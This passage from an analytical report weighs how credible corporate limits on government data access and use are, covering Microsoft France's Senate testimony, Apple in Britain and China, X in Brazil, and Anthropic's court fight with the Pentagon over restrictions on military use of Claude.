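On 10 June (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025), six weeks after the announcement, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data Microsoft held about French citizens would never go to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that" (French Senate, *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*).

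He added that it had never happened but that Microsoft must comply with valid requests, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he also described the company's contractual promise to resist requests that are not well founded.

Carniaux's answer made headlines, although it did not contradict anything in the April announcement. Microsoft had promised to fight, and he said what would happen if it lost, which the announcement had left out where it dealt with data. The senators could ask about this because they, not the company, chose the question. That was probably at least as important as his being under oath.

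False testimony under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Because the penalty falls only on liars, the oath meets Spence's condition for a good signal. The oath works best for statements about the past. A prosecutor could in principle prove that Microsoft had already handed over a ministry's files when a witness denied it, but could hardly prove that a witness who promised future resistance did not mean it. Carniaux's admission would have been credible even without an oath, because it damaged his employer.

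An oath also doesn't ensure that a witness will answer. The French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records an inquiry hearing on 13 May 2026 at which de Bilbao swore that Microsoft had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. She also said there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years.

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, and its chair, Philippe Latombe, then asked whether Microsoft would be legally bound to hand over data once a judge had upheld the demand and every appeal had failed. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft contests such demands and that technical safeguards made disclosure almost impossible. When Chatelain pressed her, De Bilbao said she was not a specialist and offered a written answer. Google Cloud's representative said his company obeys judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain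 took the other companies' silence as a yes.

De Bilbao's statements about the past deserve more weight than an unsigned web page, but she can swear only to what she knows. If an American order were served on Microsoft's headquarters with a ban on discussing it, the head of the French subsidiary might never hear of it.

Latombe began the questioning by saying that Microsoft had dismissed an employee a few days after his sworn testimony to the Senate, and that the company's boss had called one of the employee's answers a stupid answer to a stupid question. De Bilbao assumed that he meant Carniaux and said that Carniaux's departure had "strictly nothing" to do with the hearing. Latombe offered no evidence of a link, and de Bilbao gave no other reason for the departure. Future witnesses may still suspect a link, and if they fear for their jobs they have good reason to answer as vaguely as she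 did.

### How customers responded

Any customer backlash against Microsoft over Carniaux's answer was slow. Before he testified, the French education ministry had awarded a contract for Microsoft products worth an estimated €75 million over four years. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, asked whether the April commitments were "more theatre or reality" and pointed out that Microsoft knows how hard and expensive it is for customers to leave its cloud.

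In October 2025 *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Wattebled, Uzenat and colleagues, 2025) proposed that no supplier under a public contract for cloud services should be subject to foreign laws that could force it to hand over the data. The bill came directly out of the Senate inquiry. Two months later a Senate committee narrowed it to sensitive data, exempted towns of fewer than 30,000 people and postponed its start to January 2030.

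The rapporteur, Richard (2025), gave cost as one reason in *Rapport*. Cloud services with SecNumCloud, the French security certificate that requires protection from foreign laws, cost 25 to 40 percent more than the same supplier's ordinary services. That premium is roughly what a customer must pay for stronger protection than a promise to go to court, and the committee thought many local authorities could not afford it.

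Some customers are leaving Microsoft, including France's national platform for health data. The platform has run on Microsoft's cloud since shortly after its creation in 2019, under an arrangement that was supposed to last two years. It had recently begun to move away, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, which summarises the final report of the National Assembly inquiry. The inquiry examined that report on 8 July 2026, after 45 hearings (French National Assembly, *Compte rendu n° 47*, 2026).

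## What exactly was promised: Apple in Britain and China, and X in Brazil

Microsoft promised its European customers that it would go to court, and some of them took this to mean that their data was safe. Such misunderstandings are common because a stated limit often contains a condition that users overlook. The firm can then keep to the limit exactly as stated while users get less than they expected.

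A company can limit a promise by country, method or time, or by adding the exception "unless the law requires it". The wordings below are invented but typical. A backdoor is a deliberate way around a product's encryption.

| Bound | Typical wording | What the firm can do without breaking its word |
|---|---|---|
| Country | "Customers in the United States get full encryption" | Drop the encryption anywhere else |
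| Method | "We will never build a backdoor" | Give access by another route, or stop encrypting |
| Time | "We have no plans to do this" | Make plans next month |
| Law | "We never share your data unless the law requires it" | Hand over whatever a valid order covers, including orders under laws passed later |

These bounds are not always evasive, since a firm with customers in a hundred countries cannot honestly promise to defy all their courts. But the bounds may be in a different document from the promise. Apple's statement that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will has no end date and no exception for legal orders. Customers are unlikely to read Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines*, written for governments and the police, which state that nothing in them creates enforceable rights against Apple and that its policies may change.

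### Britain's notice of January 2025

A technical capability notice is a British order that a company keep the ability to give investigators access to data. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, point out that investigators still need a warrant for surveillance. The notice makes sure that the company can carry out the warrant, if necessary by removing encryption it applied. The law forbids the company to reveal the notice without the home secretary's permission.

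The home secretary gave Apple a notice in January 2025, and The Washington Post reported it on 7 February. The notice's text is still secret. The best public description comes from a set of "assumed facts" that allowed judges to hear arguments in open court without anyone confirming that the notice existed. Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data* reported that, under these facts, Apple had to provide and maintain a capability to disclose data from its cloud backup service and remove encryption "where practicable". The obligation covered iCloud users worldwide. Each warrant would have to name a target or a single investigation, so the notice did not allow bulk surveillance.

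Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data and can therefore comply with a warrant for it. It cannot read backups that customers protect with Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional encryption setting introduced in 2022. On 21 February 2025 Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain and did not give a reason.

Apple listed the ten categories of data, including backups, photos and notes, that lost the option of end-to-end encryption in Britain. Another 15, including saved passwords and health data, stayed end-to-end encrypted by default, as did the messaging service iMessage.

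Apple's statement about iMessage was true but easy to misread. By default, an iCloud backup of an iPhone includes a copy of the key to any messages stored in iCloud, so Apple can read them. Customers in other countries can prevent this by turning on ADP, but new customers in Britain can prevent it only by turning off iCloud backups.

Apple also said that it could not switch ADP off for British customers who already used it, and that they would have to do so themselves within a certain period to keep their iCloud accounts. In December 2026 Alexander Cohen, a blogger who covers the dispute, wrote in a comment under Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026) that Apple had still not made them do it. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if he is right, British customers can have different protection depending on whether they turned on ADP before February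 2025.

### From a worldwide demand to a British one

The Trump administration objected to a British order that covered Americans' data. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Apple did not restore Advanced Data Protection (EFF, 2025), and within weeks the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users. The newspaper dated it to September, but Reuters later dated it to July.

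On 6 October the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's challenge to the first notice because of a "change in circumstances". Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that both sides had agreed to the dismissal. Bernard Keenan, a surveillance law specialist at University College London, suggested that they might have come to an arrangement, or that Apple doubted it could beat the narrower order. Any such arrangement did not last, since Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Launches New Legal Challenge Against UK Backdoor Demand* (2026), the complaint concerns the demand for British users' backups.

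While the British government's demand was worldwide, Apple's withdrawal of ADP gave the government what it wanted in Britain, and Apple refused the rest. On 7 February 2025, according to the summary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Washington Post had predicted that Apple would probably stop offering encrypted storage in Britain and that this would not satisfy the demand for access in other countries. The second notice asked only for British users' data, so the same withdrawal then gave the government nearly everything it asked for. The main exception was the data of customers who still had ADP turned on.

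A demand limited to one country's users depends on deciding who those users are. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption* asked how Apple could distinguish British citizens from Americans living in Britain, or from British people in the United States. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International warned that the new order might be as big a threat to worldwide security as the old one. That would probably be true if Apple built a way into encrypted accounts, because the same software could open an account anywhere. Removing an optional setting in one country does not weaken it elsewhere. Apple's promise not to build a way in therefore protected its foreign customers but did little for new customers in Britain.

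### Refusal or compliance?

Apple presents its conduct as a refusal. When its first case ended in October 2025, it repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that Apple appeared to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP). AppleInsider had similarly said in February 2025 that switching off the encryption technically complied with the law without creating a backdoor.

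These descriptions are compatible. Apple's promise never to build a backdoor was about method, and Apple had not promised to keep offering ADP in every country. British customers who took the promise to mean "the police will never be able to get my backups" misunderstood it.

Apple's refusal to build a secret way into ADP still helped British customers, even though it withdrew the feature. If Apple had built one, they would have gone on trusting encryption that no longer protected them from the government. After the withdrawal, anyone who read Apple's announcement knew which data Apple could open, and could move that data elsewhere.

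The government spokesperson quoted by Martin said that Apple had helped the police for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." Whether this is fair depends on the starting point. Until December 2022 Apple could open any customer's iCloud backup, so a notice limited to British users preserves an ability it had then. But by January 2025 Apple could not open the backups of customers who had turned on ADP. The government wanted to end that option, so those customers would lose a protection they already had. The spokesperson's statement came after the government had replaced its first notice with a narrower one, and it is hard to reconcile with that first notice, which covered users worldwide.

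The withdrawal is weaker evidence of Apple's resolve than the headlines suggested. Apple probably lost very little money by it, since ADP is free and customers have to find it and turn it on. A firm with little resolve that wanted to avoid a legal fight could have done the same.

At least at first, a weak firm could also have taken the easier option of building the access in secret, and the law would have forbidden anyone involved to talk about it. In the model from earlier in the report, a low chance of exposure makes hidden compliance attractive. Apple instead made an announcement that showed something was wrong. The evidence is weaker because The Washington Post had published the story two weeks earlier, which made a secret arrangement much harder to hide.

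### What the tribunal confirmed in November 2026

For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. Its lawyers argued that even confirming it would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 three judges rejected that argument. They ruled that the government had not shown it would be damaging to reveal, "as is the case", that the home secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice.

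The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment (2026) lists the public evidence, including Gabbard's announcement, which had more than three million views, and newspaper reports that cited Home Office sources and senior British officials. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about the notice (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026). They also found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the newspaper briefings, although the Home Office said its leak investigations had found no source.

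Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) describes the decision as an interim ruling that affects how much of the trial can take place in public. The ruling does not reveal what the notice requires, and the judges handed down two further judgments that the public cannot read. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful. The trial was due in December 2026, but the parties agreed that this was impractical and now expect it in the first half of 2027.

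The tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside Britain. The other, which matters more to British users, is whether the government can use the power to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. Apple has said that it hopes to offer British users its highest level of protection again. If it wins on this second ground and the notice falls, it will no longer have a legal reason to withhold ADP in Britain. Restoring the feature would then be much better evidence of what Apple values than repeating its promise about backdoors, because customers could check for it in their phone settings.

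### iCloud in mainland China

Apple made a much larger concession in China without breaking that promise. Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, has operated iCloud for accounts registered on the mainland since 28 February 2018. Apple made the change because of the 2017 law on storing data in China. These customers' photos, documents, contacts, emails and backups are stored in China, and the terms of service give both Apple and Guizhou-Cloud access to the data.

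Apple also moved the encryption keys for these accounts to China. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese authorities would be able to use their own legal system instead of going through American courts. Apple said it had lobbied against the change and that its only alternative was to discontinue iCloud in China. It also said it had created no backdoors and would keep control of the keys.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Apple controls encryption keys kept in a building run by a state-owned company. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers there, and security experts told the newspaper that Apple would struggle to keep the government out. The newspaper found no proof that the government had gained access, and Apple said it had never compromised its users' security.

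The legal change is easier to see. American law generally bars American companies from giving foreign police the contents of customers' accounts unless the request goes through the American legal system, but it does not bind Guizhou-Cloud. According to Apple's figures, which the newspaper compiled, Apple gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud content in the three years before the Chinese law took effect and challenged 42 requests. In the three years afterwards, it provided content in nine cases and challenged three requests. The numbers are small, but they cover only the requests that Apple chose to report.

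Almost nothing that happened in China would therefore have broken Apple's promise not to build a backdoor, because a state doesn't need one if the law lets it demand the data from the company that stores it.

Customers in mainland China may now have an option that new British customers lack. Apple said in its British announcement that ADP "continues to be available everywhere else in the world", and in 2022 it said that availability would include China. If ADP is still available there, a customer in Shanghai can use it to prevent both Apple and Guizhou-Cloud from reading an iPhone backup. The Chinese government could presumably end this whenever it chose.

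Apple has also removed many apps from its Chinese store, including the New York Times app around the start of 2017 and hundreds of virtual private network (VPN) apps later that year. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp, Threads, Signal and Telegram after an order from the internet regulator. According to Apple figures reported by The New York Times, in the two years to June 2020 Apple approved 91 percent of the Chinese government's requests to remove apps and took down 1,217 of them. It approved 40 percent of requests from all other countries and took down 253 apps.

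Apple explains these removals by saying that it follows the law wherever it does business. This policy applies the "unless the law requires it" exception consistently, so users get the least protection where the law is harshest. It also limits the protection that other companies can offer. A customer might trust Signal because it cannot read its users' messages, but its encryption does not help someone who cannot install the app.

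### X in Brazil

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, made a promise with almost no limits. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Musk wrote that "principles matter more than profit" and that X was lifting all the restrictions, even though it would probably lose all its revenue in Brazil and have to close its office there.

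Musk had named the penalty in advance, which firms rarely do. But X's Brazilian lawyers told the court later that month that the company would obey its orders. The dispute resumed in August, when X closed its Brazilian office and said that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The company kept the service running for users in Brazil.

Brazilian law requires foreign internet companies to have a legal representative in the country. When X did not name one, Moraes ordered the whole network blocked on 30 August. Anyone who used a VPN to get around the block faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000. A five-justice panel unanimously upheld the block on 2 September. The court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk controls through SpaceX.

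X gave way about three weeks after the block began. It named a representative, blocked the accounts the court had listed and paid fines totalling 28.6 million reais (about $5 million), part of which the court took from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink. Service resumed on 8 October. X said it would continue to defend free speech "within the boundaries of the law", a limit that Musk had not included in his April post.

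X probably gave in because it was losing a market of more than 20 million users to rivals such as Bluesky, which gained over two million new accounts in the first few days of the block. X could argue that it never really changed its position, because Musk had written in 2022 that by free speech he simply meant "that which matches the law". Refusing Moraes's orders as illegal and later accepting the courts' judgment would be consistent with that definition. However, X held out for almost three weeks after the panel had ruled against it. It had also treated similar orders differently in India, where it withheld accounts on the government's orders in February 2024 while saying that it disagreed with them.

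This refusal was not cheap talk, because X lost more than five weeks of business in one of its larger markets. A firm that didn't care about the limit would not have accepted that loss. But in the earlier model's terms, the penalty turned out to exceed the value X put on the limit plus what it gained from refusing. Anyone who judged X by its April post would have overestimated its resolve.

### Refuse, withdraw a feature, or leave

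A firm that will not obey an order can defy it openly. In Brazil, X's open defiance left users worse off than compliance would have. During the block, Brazilians lost access to all of X, including the accounts it was defending, and X blocked those accounts anyway when it came back. The same could happen in Britain, though more slowly, because the home secretary can ask a court for an injunction to enforce a notice. Open defiance makes sense mainly when the firm has good reason to think that the state will give way first.

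Withdrawing a feature does much less damage. In 2023 Apple said it would remove services such as FaceTime and iMessage from Britain if proposed changes to surveillance law forced it to weaken their security. Its withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in 2025 was consistent with that warning, though ADP was a less popular feature. Withdrawal protects foreign customers as well as an outright refusal would, but for a British customer whose backups the police want to read, it has the same effect as compliance. Since ADP covered the most sensitive material, the customers who lost most were probably those with the strongest reasons to want it.

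A firm can also leave the country, as Google did with its Chinese search engine. Signal threatened to leave Britain in 2023 over a different law and has not had to. The threat was believable because Signal is a non-profit that earns nothing from its British users. Apple would lose shops, staff and a large share of its European sales, and British iPhone owners could lose security updates, so few people would believe a threat from Apple to leave over an optional setting. Leaving also gives up any chance of challenging the order from inside the country.

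Users' losses also depend on whether they can protect themselves. British customers can make an encrypted iPhone backup on their own computer, and Apple cannot open the backup. Brazilians who tried to get around the block on X risked a fine of $9,000 a day. In mainland China, Apple has removed many of the apps that people would need to protect themselves.

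## When the state punishes and customers reward: Anthropic and the Pentagon

X gave in about three weeks after the court blocked it in Brazil. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has been refusing a Pentagon demand since February 2026, despite a government-wide ban and a defeat in a federal appeals court. The refusal also won it customers and admirers, so anyone judging its resolve has to weigh these gains against its losses.

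### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The best account of what followed is the list of undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. After an 18-month vetting process, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what military users did with Claude.

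In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all the restrictions except the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic wanted the exception for fully autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable for them. It defended the surveillance exception by arguing that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, traded emails and draft contract language on these points from December to early March.

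Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new term by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

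On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued the same day, said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change the company's position and that Anthropic would fight any designation in court.

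The talks continued despite the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked message to his staff about the dispute and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it moved to other models.

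### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. A 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law in San Francisco and the one under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under the 2018 law.

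Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation and both bans on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without any official calling them a security risk. In his four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The officials who called Anthropic a potential saboteur had threatened days earlier to declare it essential to national defence, and were still negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

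The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the 2018 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

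Katsas began with the words "any person" and "manipulate", and held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. He was prepared to believe that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and these restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

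Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch" and cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. He also allowed Hegseth to cut ties with the company entirely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him observing, on free speech, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term.

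Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She therefore thought the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not decide the free speech question.

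Her reading would encourage suppliers to be candid. If motive is irrelevant, the law treats a company that openly writes a limit into its contract the same as one that signs without objection and secretly trains its model to refuse. The majority could answer that a military operation fails just as badly in both cases.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An adversary subverting a system | Any person manipulating a product |
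| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation and both bans set aside | Designation stands |

Both courts argued from the timing. Katsas said that Anthropic's advocacy was nothing new, so it could not explain a sudden punishment. Lin said the same about its restrictions. The timing cannot show which of the two prompted the punishment, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and public criticism.

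Whether a quiet refusal would have brought the same penalty also matters for judging resolve. The government's lawyers told Lin that it would have, and she did not believe them. If she was right, Anthropic could have kept its limit without the same penalty by saying nothing. Her finding helped the company in court, but it makes the decision to go public harder to explain by principle alone. However, newspapers had been reporting both sides' positions since January, and Hegseth issued his ultimatum before Amodei published his refusal, so staying quiet may no longer have helped much.

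The judges also disagreed about a conversation with a contractor. Michael reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which, he wrote, "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Press reports in the court record say that the contractor was Palantir, a data analysis company, and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Katsas saw this as a dispute about whether the contract allowed the operation, and thought it left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that nothing in the record shows what the executive was worried about and that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had also told it that the company had no objection.

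Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The episode is poor evidence that the company would have disabled anything, but it helps explain why a military customer might worry. It also complicates Amodei's claim that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations", because someone at Anthropic had asked a question that officials heard as an objection.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the required notice by claiming urgency in a single sentence. It also says that a purported foreign terrorist organisation would have received more procedural protection, and that Hegseth's own words show retaliation.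 Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supports the petition by citing the legislative history, which he thinks shows that Congress had other threats in mind.

The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He relied on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

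### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument concerns democracy more than sabotage. Voters choose the president, who chooses the secretary of war, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that forbids lawful uses of an important technology makes military policy without answering to anyone, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The appeals court majority agreed that balancing the risks of AI weapons was a job for the president and the secretary, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

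Terms such as "mass surveillance" need interpretation, and a supplier could dispute a particular use in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief in support of the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticized Lin's ruling and objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The dispute over the Maduro operation is a fair example of what he means.

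According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in either use of AI that Anthropic forbids: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. Sceptics ask why the Pentagon then fought so hard against the two restrictions. An official could reply that he would reject a supplier's veto even over something he did not plan to do. But Parnell's assurance does not answer Anthropic's objection that the law permits too much surveillance.

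Amodei concedes most of the democratic argument. He has written that operational decisions belong to the military, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument is a very good reason to end a contract, which Lin's rulings left the Pentagon free to do. It gives much less support to Hegseth's order that contractors stop all dealings with the company, including work that has nothing to do with the military. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a comment on the April order in the conservative magazine National Review, called the label "plain old bullying".

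The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld lies between these two measures. The 2018 act lets an agency bar a supplier from the agency's own contracts and from subcontracted work done for the agency. This is easier to defend, because a contractor's product that depends on Claude could fail the Pentagon as badly as Claude itself could.

### Losses and gains

In the model from earlier in the report, outsiders can learn something from a refusal only if the penalty (c) minus the commercial gain (b) is more than a weak firm would accept. Losing its contract was the smallest part of Anthropic's penalty. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of the company's annualised revenue, which the news aggregator Particle News puts at roughly $14 billion in February. Google earned a larger share of its revenue in China when it stopped censoring there.

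The threatened ban was far more serious. Anthropic told Lin that, if the government's measures stood in full, they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the risks of dealing with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions a year had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

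These figures should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic was asking a judge for emergency relief and so had a strong incentive to describe the harm as large. The losses it documented were also much smaller than the ones it forecast. In its October 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

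Lin's injunction removed much of the threat within a month, and the administration reportedly let civilian agencies and contractors use Claude again. The Pentagon kept switching to other models, however, and by mid-June had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to them, according to Fortune (2026). Some contractors may leave too, even where the law does not require it. After the September ruling, the Law360 legal analysis *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions in lost business.

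The gains are harder to isolate. Press reports at the time said that Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the ban. Anthropic's annualised revenue climbed from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June. Most of that growth had nothing to do with the Pentagon, since demand for AI models was rising quickly anyway. But if 1 percent of the increase came from customers attracted by the refusal, they added $330 million a year, more than three times the value of the lost contract. Covering a loss of $3 billion would take about 9 percent of the increase.

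Engineers' goodwill may matter as much to an AI company as its customers do. Thirty-eight people who work in AI, including employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic competes to hire these people, though their signatures do not show that any of them applied for a job there.

Demand was also growing faster than Anthropic's supply of computing power. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its product can quickly replace a customer who leaves, so losing the Pentagon cost Anthropic less than the contract's value. For the same reason, new users were worth less to Anthropic than they would have been to a company with spare capacity.

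Anthropic's expectations on 26 February matter more than the outcome. Suppose it thought the full ban would cost $3 billion and had a one-in-four chance of surviving in court. Its expected loss was then $750 million, plus the contract. A company that did not care about the limit might have given up the contract alone for the publicity, but it would have been unlikely to risk the ban as well unless it expected enormous public support or was sure that Hegseth was bluffing.

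### Principle, marketing or misjudgment

Anthropic says it refused on principle, and the court record supports this in a way that outsiders can rarely check. In private emails from December onwards, Amodei defended the same two exceptions he later defended in public. He also gave up every other restriction, which suggests that he was not holding out for the sake of it.

Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its red lines. Michael presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. On both accounts, Anthropic's private position was more flexible than its vow that no punishment would move it. A sceptic can fairly say that the company was defending its right to decide as well as the limit itself.

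In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for "public relations". Amodei had published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and discussed them with The New York Times on 12 February. He released his final refusal a day before the deadline, while talks continued. But the emails show both men complaining about the press coverage, and Amodei apologised for the leaked message because escalation was not in the company's interest. A company seeking attention had less reason to apologise. Anthropic surely knew that many of its users and staff would approve of the refusal, but marketing alone does not explain why it took the same position in private for months.

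Anthropic may also have misjudged the negotiation. Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable, and no American company had received the supply chain label before. Anthropic could easily have concluded that he would carry out neither threat. Michael's email of 4 March shows that he, the Pentagon's negotiator, still expected a deal five days after the deadline. On this account, each side thought the other would give way.

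A firm that has misjudged the penalty can be expected to concede once it sees the real one, as X did. Anthropic has held out, even after losing in September. But its vow of 27 February made it harder to back down, so a company with only moderate resolve might now hold out as well. Anthropic's conduct in the two days between Hegseth's ultimatum and Amodei's answer is therefore better evidence of its resolve than its conduct in the nine months since. During those two days, Anthropic knew what Hegseth was threatening and had not yet promised to hold out whatever the punishment, although it had already made its limits public.

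The evidence suggests that Anthropic meant what it said and underestimated how far the administration would go. Other documents could change that assessment. Internal forecasts from those two days would show what sales the company expected to lose and gain. The text of any settlement would show whether the company keeps the two exceptions when it has a financial reason to drop them quietly. Contracts with other governments would also help, because a firm concerned about autonomous weapons should refuse to let allied armies use its technology for them too.

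### What one kept limit predicts about others

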